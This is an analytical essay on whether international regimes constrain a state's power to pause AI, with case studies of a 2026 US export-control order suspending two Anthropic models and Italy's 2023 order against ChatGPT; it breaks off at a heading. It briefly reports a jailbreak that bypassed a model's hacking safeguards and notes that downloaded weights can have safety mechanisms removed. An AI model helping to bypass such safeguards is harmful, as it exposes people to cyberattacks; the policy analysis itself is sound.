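# Whether International AI Regimes Limit a State's Power to Pause AI

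## National pauses, international regimes and reversibility

A pause is a temporary stop to the training or deployment of an AI system. One state can order a pause alone, or several can agree on one. Most states that might want to pause alone also belong to international regimes, which consist of rules, binding or voluntary, that several states share and the bodies that apply them. Trade agreements and the European Union's AI Act are examples. The treaties that some researchers have drafted to halt advanced AI would also be regimes if states signed them.

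To examine whether such regimes take away a state's power to pause AI, suppose a government learns on a Friday that a widely used model is dangerous, and its ministers ask what they are allowed to stop by Monday without anyone's consent. The model is general-purpose, so it can perform many different tasks and companies can build it into many products. An instruction to "stop it" could therefore mean many different orders to different firms in different countries.

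### What a state can stop, and where

A training pause stops developers from building a model or training it further. During training, a developer's computers set the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors to train and only a few to run. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that favours an international halt. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 processors far more easily than they can find every small cluster, and Barnett concludes that governments will find it much easier to restrain training than use.

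A deployment pause stops the offering or use of an existing model. The ministers' problem calls for this kind of pause, because halting work on the model's successor would leave the present one running on Monday. Barnett worries about models that can automate AI research, because a developer could use one internally to make rapid progress without a large training run. Neither a ban on large training runs nor a ban on sales to the public would prevent this.

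Only a state with power over the developer or its computers can order a training pause. Any state can attempt a deployment pause on its own territory, but how well it works depends on who controls the system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six sites at which someone can halt an agentic system, meaning a model joined to a program that acts through other software.

| Site | Who usually controls it | Why a halt there is partial |
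|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Other software may still carry out instructions already issued |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The program may retry or take another route |
| The server running the program | Deployer or cloud operator | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program keeps going |
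| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls govern buying chips, not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Outside effects remain, and logs may be lost |

A state that hosts the developer can give orders to most of the parties in the middle column. A state that only imports the service can give orders to the deployers (local firms that use the model), the power company and perhaps a cloud operator. The model provider, which controls two of the six sites, is abroad. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) describe the political side of this split in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has little incentive to bind itself through international agreements. Most developing countries have no frontier developer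 and depend on technology from the United States or China.

A government does not automatically have the legal power to stop an AI developer based in its country. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open question whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow, and under which powers. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) provides a partial answer, reporting that an export-control order led Anthropic to disable two models for all customers in June 2026.

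Elsewhere, domestic law provides few powers to stop AI. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, from statutes to company policies, and found a binding requirement to stop anything in only seven. Korea and Vietnam are among the exceptions. The head of any central Korean agency may demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and Vietnamese authorities may require a system's temporary suspension after a serious incident. California, home to several of the largest developers, has no such power. Its officials proposed one in November 2026, and according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, the underlying containment procedures would cover training as well as access.

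Perez also had two language models code 1,213 incidents of AI harm. In 972 of them, nobody stopped the system. In 632 of those cases, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority or the technology for it did not exist. Legal authority was what was missing in 506. He warns that this split depends on a coding rule that counts deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. For agentic systems, 30 of the 35 gaps were technical. Even with that caveat, a government that finds it cannot act should check whether its own laws give it the authority before it blames a treaty.

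### Four ways a regime can limit a pause

Even if a state has the domestic power to pause AI, an international regime can still hinder a pause by forbidding it, moving the decision to a shared body, putting the computers beyond the state's reach, or making the pause costly.

A prohibition is often the weakest of these constraints in the first few days of a pause, though it looks the most severe. A state that has promised its trading partners open access for digital services has formally given up the right to block one at will, but a minister can still sign an order to do so. The service would stop within days, while the dispute over whether the order was lawful would follow months later. The treaty may also contain a security exception, which lets a state depart from its obligations in order to protect its essential security interests. The dispute is then about whether the danger falls within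 the exception. A prohibition can constrain a state sooner where national courts apply the shared rules directly, since a company might get the order suspended within days.

Under the EU AI Act, as Perez describes it, national authorities can restrict AI systems on their markets, while the European Commission has the power to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Whether a member state can also act against the model on which a system is built depends on whether the Commission's power is an exclusive competence, meaning one that only the shared body may exercise. If it is, national ministers who want to pause a model can try to persuade the Commission to act, but they cannot order the pause themselves.

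Distance is a different kind of limit, because a state cannot overcome it through defiance. If a model runs on servers in another country, no one at home can carry out an order to switch them off. A regime can create this situation by design, for instance when several states pool their processors in one place or agree that the machines will run only if a set number of states consent. Ordinary corporate structure can also create it. Barnett and Scher ask whether the foreign subsidiaries and contractors of American AI companies would hamper even the US government in a shutdown.

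Retaliation and compensation leave a state's power to pause AI intact but penalise its use. A trading partner may raise tariffs, or a foreign investor may claim damages for lost business. These penalties come after the pause begins, but ministers who expect them may never order it. There is some evidence that the expectation alone is enough to deter governments. Wilkinson and colleagues count fear of an American backlash among the pressures that have moved the EU from safety towards competitiveness, and they report that anxiety about access to frontier technology has made middle powers less interested in strict rules. Neither pressure depended on a treaty. A state outside every trade agreement could still face tariffs or lose its supply of chips, so only the additional penalties that a regime creates should count against the regime. An agreement that confines retaliation to what arbitrators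 allow might even reduce the penalties.

### Minimum standards and full harmonisation

Whether a shared rule forbids a stricter national measure often depends on how the states drafted it. Suppose ten states agree that developers must test a model for dangerous capabilities before selling it. If the rule is a minimum standard, each state must require at least that test. A state may also require a second test, or suspend a model that passed the first, because the rule doesn't guarantee developers that passing is enough.

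Full harmonisation makes the common rule a ceiling as well as a floor. A developer whose model passes may sell it in all ten states, so a state that suspends the model anyway takes away a right the developer has under the rule. States accept ceilings because companies then face one rule instead of ten, and because a ceiling stops a neighbour from presenting protectionism as a safety measure. However, a state with a concern the drafters did not foresee may have to persuade the others before it acts.

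The SAFE AI Act, a US proposal that three members of Congress released in outline in November 2026, is an example of the minimum-standard form, though within one federation. It would include emergency authority to stop dangerous models. According to Bureau of AI's blog post *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, Representative Jacobs, one of the three, called it a floor and not a ceiling, so that individual states could adopt stronger protections.

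A state can sometimes act alone even under full harmonisation. Harmonisation binds only on the matters it covers, so a state may be able to act under a law with another purpose, such as privacy. The common rule may also include a safeguard procedure, which lets a state restrict a product immediately and have the measure reviewed later, instead of having to ask permission first. Article 82 of the EU AI Act works roughly this way for "high-risk" systems, the Act's category for AI in sensitive uses. According to Perez, a national authority that finds such a system dangerous despite its compliance must require the operator to remove the risk, and the Commission then decides whether the national measure was justified.

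### Two ways a regime can help

The ministers in the example already know that the model is dangerous, but a real government might not. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, and that governments cannot coordinate a response to threats they don't know about. They recommend links between national AI safety institutes (public bodies that test models), emergency lines modelled on the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington, and thresholds of unacceptable risk that states agree on in advance. They also recommend that each state decide on its crisis powers, and what triggers them, before it needs them. Their historical cases are mixed. Channels between technical experts helped in the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017, but in the COVID-19 pandemic, disputes over the origin of the virus and a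 weak World Health Organization left states to improvise. Still, a regime that only passes on warnings does little to limit a state's freedom and may give it the days it needs to act.

International regimes can also help a state pause by assuring it that rivals will stop too. Barnett argues that a state which slows AI development alone risks falling behind, so sustained restraint of almost any kind requires verification between states. If he is right, a treaty that limits a government's choices may also be what allows it to pause at all. Barnett and Scher suggest that a domestic pause might suffice for a short time if the United States had a large lead, but that China would have to stop as well if the lead were small or nonexistent. They also consider having the United States halt first, use its lead to negotiate, and show by what it gives up that it takes the danger seriously.

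The weight of this argument depends on the kind of pause. A rival that keeps going could gain a great deal if a state halts training for months, but it gains next to nothing if one product is unavailable for a weekend. The argument also applies only to states in the race. A country without a frontier developer has no lead to lose, although it may fear for its supply. Assurance therefore matters most to the few states that can order a training pause, and for them it deserves as much weight as the four limits. It does little for an importing state that wants one service off its market within days.

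### Reversibility

Ministers will sign an order more readily if they can reverse it. Reversibility is how quickly and fully a state can undo a measure and its effects. It has three parts: who can lift the measure and how fast, whether the earlier situation can return, and whether anyone can undo the danger itself. A measure can be reversible in one of these respects but not another, and the measures open to a state differ widely on all three.

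The Californian proposal is fairly complete on how a shutdown order would be lifted. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an order would take effect at once, developers could ask a court for a temporary injunction against it, and officials would rescind it once the imminent danger had passed. Few laws go this far, and Perez found that none of the seven instruments with a binding stop fully sets out when operation may resume. International agreement can also make a pause harder to lift, because a state that joins a joint halt by its own signature may need the other parties' agreement, or a long notice period, to leave.

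Lifting a pause order does not undo all of its effects. A provider that hosts its own model can switch it back on with the weights intact, but clinics and banks that relied on it will have had to manage without it, and some customers will have moved to a competitor. S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez found only one other proposal that weighs the harm that stopping could cause. After a training pause, a developer can resume from its last saved copy of the model, but it cannot recover the months that a rival gained.

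Whether a dangerous model can be recalled depends above all on whether the developer has published its weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts a model can monitor and limit its use, revoke access, update the safeguards, or discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this to a downloaded copy, and whoever holds that copy can remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds no way to roll back all existing copies. For that reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the release decision as a point of control and discusses staged release, in which a developer opens access step by step and monitors the effects. After full release, a government can still order local firms to stop using the model and local sites to stop offering it, but existing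 copies remain. Even the largest open models, which Barnett puts at around one terabyte, fit on a portable drive.

Keeping the weights private is of limited help, because training leaves many copies on many processors, and a developer could delete them all and still be unable to prove it to a rival state. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. He also rates fifteen developments by how hard they would be to undo. He considers a state's refusal of international inspection reversible, the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. These ratings are one researcher's judgments rather than measurements, but their order is plausible, because a government that refuses inspection can later accept it, while a model that has been downloaded remains in other people's hands.

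The asymmetry favours acting early, since a state can lift a mistaken pause but cannot withdraw a mistaken release, though this does not settle every case. Barnett and Scher, who want a halt, concede that false alarms could be costly. A pause on publication would also forgo benefits of open weights, including independent research and less dependence on a few providers. Reducing that dependence matters particularly to importing states, because no foreign government can switch off from abroad a model running on a country's own servers. If copies have spread among thousands of local users, however, the country's own government may be unable to switch it off either.

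## The US order that suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the United States paused the deployment of two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by sending a letter to their developer, Anthropic. The San Francisco company had released them three days earlier. No binding AI treaty applied to the United States, and Congress had passed no law on recalling dangerous models. The case is a test of how fast a developer's host state can act when no AI regime limits it, and of how its action affects everyone else.

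### From release to restoration

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards meant to block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said the US government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

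Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. Senior officials learned of it and wanted the models taken down. According to press reports collected in Christakis's *The Anthropic episode*, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, and eventually gave it a ninety-minute ultimatum. Anthropic's statements mention no such deadline. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the formal letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, and it later said that the order took effect immediately.

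In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, wherever they were, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The order still allowed Americans to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled the models for everyone. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, was using Mythos and was also affected.

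Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to restore access to Mythos 5 for about 100 approved organisations. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, ending the order after eighteen days. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

The terms of the lifting are only partly public. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) he did not elaborate. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, found it unclear what the company had had to do. Anthropic gave its own account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and this blocked the technique in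 the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, at the price of refusing more harmless coding requests. The company also made four promises:

- It would give the government earlier access to test models that advance capabilities relevant to national security.
- It would report serious jailbreaks quickly.
- It would put staff and computing power into joint research.
- It would help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

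Anthropic presented these as an extension of its existing work with the government. It is not clear from either side's statements whether Lutnick had made any of them a condition.

### The "is informed" letter

The government did not publish its order, so lawyers at first had to guess its legal basis. On 16 June Bloomberg published a copy that confirmed their guess, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

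The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its main authority over exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which implement the Act. The bureau ordinarily controls a new item by writing a public rule, which takes time. It can act faster by sending one company a private "is informed" letter to notify it that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. The company must comply at once, and there is no public notice and comment beforehand, as there would be for a rule. Anthropic's licence requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

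These letters are usually narrow. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce normally uses them to tell an American firm that it needs a licence to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, because those buyers may be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. A public restriction often follows. But the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, for models that had faced no export restriction until that evening. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

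That breadth fits badly with the regulation Lutnick cited, which concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He warned of an unacceptable risk that the models would reach such users, but under his order a Canadian programmer needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did. Lutnick also cited a clause of the 2018 Act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

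The order covered foreigners living in the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company in California releases controlled technology to a French engineer in the next office, the law treats this as an export to France. An export order could therefore apply to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends and receives text, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The bureau has classified cloud computing as a service outside its regulations, and it explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law had not traditionally covered such access.

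Commerce could respond with two arguments. First, a foreign laboratory can ask a model a massive number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation, so access might amount to releasing the technology slowly. Second, individual answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyberweapon. *Harvard Law Review* finds neither argument convincing. The deemed-export rule does not cover the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. As for individual answers, the letter restricted the models themselves and specified no dangerous outputs. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but he also doubts that remote use is an export.

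Export law has another gap, which matters more for anyone who wants to copy this pause: it offers no obvious basis for stopping an American from using an American model at home. Christakis, who teaches law in Grenoble, points this out, and he thinks the other emergency powers would have been slower or more open to challenge. The officials' first request suggests that they wanted the models off for everybody. If so, they probably could not have ordered that result, and they got it because Anthropic could not tell its American users from the rest. A developer that verified nationality could have obeyed the same letter and kept serving the whole domestic market.

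### What the order reached

The order paused deployment. It required a licence to export or transfer two finished models, but left Anthropic free to train others. Anthropic trained its new classifier while the order was in force, and its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout.

Training might still have suffered if the order had lasted longer. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* predicted early on that the government would relent because American laboratories depend on foreign nationals to develop their models. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government. Eighteen days was too short to show how large this effect would be, but the order suggests that a government can hinder training without ordering a pause, by restricting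 who may work on a model.

The order did not cover competing models. Anthropic gave the tasks in the Amazon report to other models and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight models that Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in this result. But according to Christakis, *The New York Times* reported that some of the officials involved later considered the document that had caused the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the capabilities it described.

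If that is right, the order took little away from attackers, who could turn to another model the same evening. There was still reason for concern, because Fable 5 had stronger abilities behind its safeguards than the Amazon researchers had reached, and a better jailbreak might have exposed them. Anthropic replies that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, though it expected that someone eventually would.

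The letter did affect one rival indirectly. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to selected partners the government had approved. The administration had requested this but had not ordered it. Two weeks earlier, officials had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause voluntarily, but OpenAI was presumably easier to persuade after seeing a competitor lose its best product. OpenAI added that it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default.

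### The dispute over the reasons

The government's public case came largely from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, whose account Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, which he likened to making a cyberweapon operable. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or pull the model, and reluctantly used export control as a last resort when Anthropic refused. Lutnick's letter gave a different reason, which concerned foreign military intelligence. The two reasons are compatible, since a foreign service could use a jailbreak, but Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics and that the company had received only verbal evidence.

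Anthropic argued that the fault was narrow. It described the technique as asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, which security staff do every day. It warned that applying this standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But the company also said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power in an essay days before the letter arrived.

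People who otherwise agree on little about AI policy criticized the order. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of AI oversight objected that the administration had bypassed its own voluntary review framework and used "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues from a free-market position that all software has flaws that need patching, and that a flaw of this sort is not a national security crisis. Their agreement about the June order would not extend to a statute, because the first critic wants a better power to stop models, while the second doubts that this situation called for any such power.

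*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had made the legal case against itself by advertising its product as dangerous. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the order cartoonish but speculated that people who fear extinction from AI might welcome it for slowing development.

Several commentators suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. This doesn't prove that Lutnick acted in bad faith, but he gave so little evidence for his decision that outsiders had no good way to tell whether it was a safety measure or a punishment.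 A government that wants other developers to accept its orders needs them to be able to tell the difference.

### Allies without a remedy

The United States gave its allies no notice. The ban covered security specialists in partner countries who had been using the models for defence, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that Downing Street asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one. It also lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the bodies cut off. ENISA may have had less to lose than this implies, since the same article says Anthropic was still discussing the agency's access only days before.

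On 14 June, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier agreed that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". In *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, Bertuzzi (2026) also reports that the Commission was studying the consequences for European users and saw a further reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty. The Commission then opened talks with the White House about access.

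French politicians from the far right to the far left went further and treated the order as proof that Washington could cut Europe off. Christakis disputes this reading. Americans also lost access to the models, and the officials' first request had covered every user, so he takes the distinction between citizens and foreigners to be a by-product of the only legal tool available. He still considers it a poor way to identify dangerous users, since the order covered a French specialist protecting a hospital network but not an American criminal.

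How much the episode hurt European security is uncertain. AI Frontiers expected little short-term harm, partly because it expected the models to return soon. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes trust between European and American security specialists as strong despite the strain, but also reports that leading experts thought the order had weakened collective defence. More than 100 of them, from the United States and allied countries, called for its removal within a week.

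Access returned more slowly for some allies than for the general public. Fable 5 came back everywhere on 1 July, but the 26 June approval for Mythos 5 covered only US organisations. Four days after that approval, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Those talks had begun before the order, so some of the delay may have been unrelated to it.

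No state appears to have invoked an international commitment against the United States. Regnier's complaint about discrimination resembles a standard argument in trade law, but he named no treaty. A case was at least conceivable because the order restricted trade. Global Trade Alert's *Government lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5* classes it as an export-related measure directed at a single firm. The United States would surely have pleaded a security exception, and no trade tribunal could have ruled within eighteen days. Other governments' silence is therefore weak evidence of whether the order was lawful under trade agreements, but it does show that those agreements gave allies no usable remedy while the models were off.

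### Speed, reversal and due process

The shutdown took only hours because Lutnick could sign the order without a vote or a foreign partner's consent, and Anthropic could cut off access by itself on the servers where it ran both models. Doubts about the order's legal basis made no difference that night, because a company facing criminal penalties will comply before it contests an order. If Anthropic had published the weights, every downloaded copy would have kept running despite the order.

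Courts were too slow to matter in the first days. The earliest known challenge came on 23 June, eleven days after the order, when an Anthropic customer called Legion sued. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian programmers. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion told the court it had lost the central tool of its development work "instantaneously" and could never recover the lost ground in such a fast market. It asked a judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Judges can restrain the government in such disputes, and in March one had blocked parts of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. But a pause of less than three weeks may end before a court decides anything.

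Lifting the order was legally just as simple. The department that had imposed the licence requirement could remove it, first for some users of one model and then for everyone, without asking another state. A government that had paused as part of a joint halt might not have had that freedom. But nobody outside the talks could predict when the pause would end. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to rescind the order, when he would do so, and who in the administration would decide. In the same letter, published in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they raised the question of whether Commerce had skipped a consultation and public notice procedure that the 2018 Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology for control.

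The order could have been just as fast without most of these defects. Lutnick could have switched the models off on Friday and published his reasons on Monday, with a date for review and a test that Anthropic had to pass. The Californian proposal for emergency shutdowns similarly combines an immediate order with access to a court. The federal government had no such procedure, partly by its own choice. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts that a White House executive order at the start of June had set up voluntary testing and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security concludes that unless the government considers broader safety rules for AI, Commerce may have only another private letter to use in the next emergency.

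An international regime might have slowed Lutnick down if it had required him to consult other governments first. Requiring him only to notify allies and explain the danger as the order went out would not have delayed him. That information would have mattered to foreign hospitals and banks running software with the same kinds of flaws, because their defenders lost a tool on Friday night without learning what the US government thought attackers could do with it.

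## National orders against ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

The US government only had to write to a company in San Francisco to pause Claude Fable 5. Most governments have no frontier developer at home, yet several have acted against foreign chatbots within days. Italy acted against ChatGPT in 2023 and the Chinese service DeepSeek in 2025. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026 and decided for themselves when to impose and lift the blocks. Italy has less freedom because it belongs to the European Union, whose data protection law can move a case from one country's regulator to another's. In March 2026 a court in Rome held that the Italian regulator should have transferred the ChatGPT case to another regulator.

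### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI, the American company that runs ChatGPT, confirmed that names, email addresses and parts of subscribers' card details might also have been visible. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation on its own initiative. On 30 March its president signed an urgent order alone, and the board ratified it on 8 April. The Garante recounts the case in a later decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024).

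He relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. The article does not authorize a ban on chatbots as such, so he ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. A chatbot cannot answer a user without processing what the user types, so the order amounted to a deployment pause. It took effect when OpenAI received it, according to Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy.

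The Garante complained that OpenAI did not properly inform people that it was collecting their data and had no adequate legal basis for training its models on that data. It also complained that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that nothing stopped children under 13 from using it, although OpenAI's own terms excluded them. None of these complaints concerned dangerous capabilities, and a regulator worried about a model's hacking ability would have struggled to base an order on the same article.

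OpenAI could estimate from users' connections whether they were in Italy, so, unlike Anthropic in 2026, it could obey the order and keep serving everyone else. But users could easily avoid the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Data on internet searches and on the anonymising network Tor showed that people made more use of tools for getting round blocks. The order therefore cut off people who made no effort to get round it, but many who depended on ChatGPT for work probably regained access within days.

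Talks began almost at once. OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 3 April, its managers met the board by video on 5 April, and on 11 April the Garante published its terms in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven conditions by 30 April:

- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training;
- let people in Italy object to that use, even if they had never used ChatGPT;
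- let them have false information about themselves corrected, or deleted where correction was technically impossible;
- show the notice to users before they registered or returned;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
- give users a simple way to keep their own conversations out of training, if it chose legitimate interest;
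- ask users their age and turn away minors.

Two more conditions had later deadlines. OpenAI had to agree an information campaign with the Garante and launch it by 15 May, and submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May. The Garante would suspend its order once OpenAI had met the first seven conditions, but it reserved the right to act again if the company fell short. These terms were more definite than anything Anthropic's customers had in June 2026.

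On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had complied, and it restored access the same day (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Restores ChatGPT in Italy, Addresses Regulator Demands*, 2023). The pause ended 29 days after the order was signed.

OpenAI complied less fully than the list suggests. It told the Garante that it was still researching how to correct false statements and that people could send requests by email or through a form. Its age check asked new users for a date of birth, which a child can make up. OpenAI did not choose an outside firm to verify ages until late September, five months after ChatGPT had returned. The Garante also objected strongly to the information campaign, because OpenAI bought newspaper space and gave an interview without first agreeing the content with the regulator.

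Even so, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with changes, within weeks, to a product that hundreds of millions of people used, including to its privacy notice and the way to opt out of training. This seems right, because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back, which gave the Garante leverage that it never regained once the service was running.

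### How the case moved to Ireland

The GDPR normally makes each national authority responsible for its own territory. A company with offices or users across Europe could then face some thirty regulators over a single practice, so the law makes an exception for cross-border processing, known as the one-stop shop. The lead authority is the one in the EU country where the company has its main establishment, broadly where it makes decisions about personal data. It runs the case and drafts the decision. The other authorities concerned can object to the draft, and if they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles the dispute.

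A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so every national regulator may act against it, and it can face a separate stop order in each member state. OpenAI was in this position in March 2023, which is why Italy could act on its own. A foreign developer that sets up a genuine headquarters in Dublin deals mainly with the Irish Data Protection Commission instead.

OpenAI gained the protection of having an establishment in Ireland while the Italian investigation was still open. OpenAI says it founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order. The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, the Irish regulator notified OpenAI that it recognised the Irish company as OpenAI's establishment under the GDPR. The Garante continued its case and, on 2 November 2024, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month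 information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court in Rome suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision. Judge Damiana Colla accepted the first ground, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority, and did not examine the others, so she did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law in 2023 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

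The Garante had tried to divide the case, sending Ireland the violations it considered ongoing and keeping those that had ended before 15 February 2024. It argued that the rules in force at the time of a violation determine who may punish it. Colla rejected this, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board. Under that opinion, a pending case passes to the new lead authority if the company creates a main establishment before the first authority makes a final decision. The Garante read the opinion as covering only continuing violations, but the Board had written that the question arose "mainly" with those, which does not exclude others. Colla added that under the Garante's approach, regulators would often disagree about whether a violation had ended, and a court would have to examine the substance of a case before deciding who could bring it. Other national authorities had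 already passed their ChatGPT files to Ireland.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal commentary on the judgment, objects that the court took the power from Italy without showing that Ireland had received it. Ireland's authority over OpenAI comes from the company's Irish establishment, which did not exist when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. If Ireland cannot punish conduct that predates the establishment and nobody else may, then no regulator can act on the launch. The Board's opinion partly answers this objection by stating that the transferred proceeding continues under the new lead authority. But the opinion is guidance and not law, as Colla acknowledged, and the commentary reasonably suggests that the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the matter. Cross-Border Data Forum points out that by March 2026 no other European authority had published a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT. The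 Garante could still appeal at that time.

The judgment does not affect the 2023 pause. OpenAI had asked the court to cancel the fine and the campaign, and in March 2023 no lead authority could have taken over the case. But the judgment weakens the Garante's threats, because companies obey stop orders partly for fear of a later penalty, and a company that can avoid the penalty by setting up in another member state in time has less to fear.

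### What Italy could still do in an emergency

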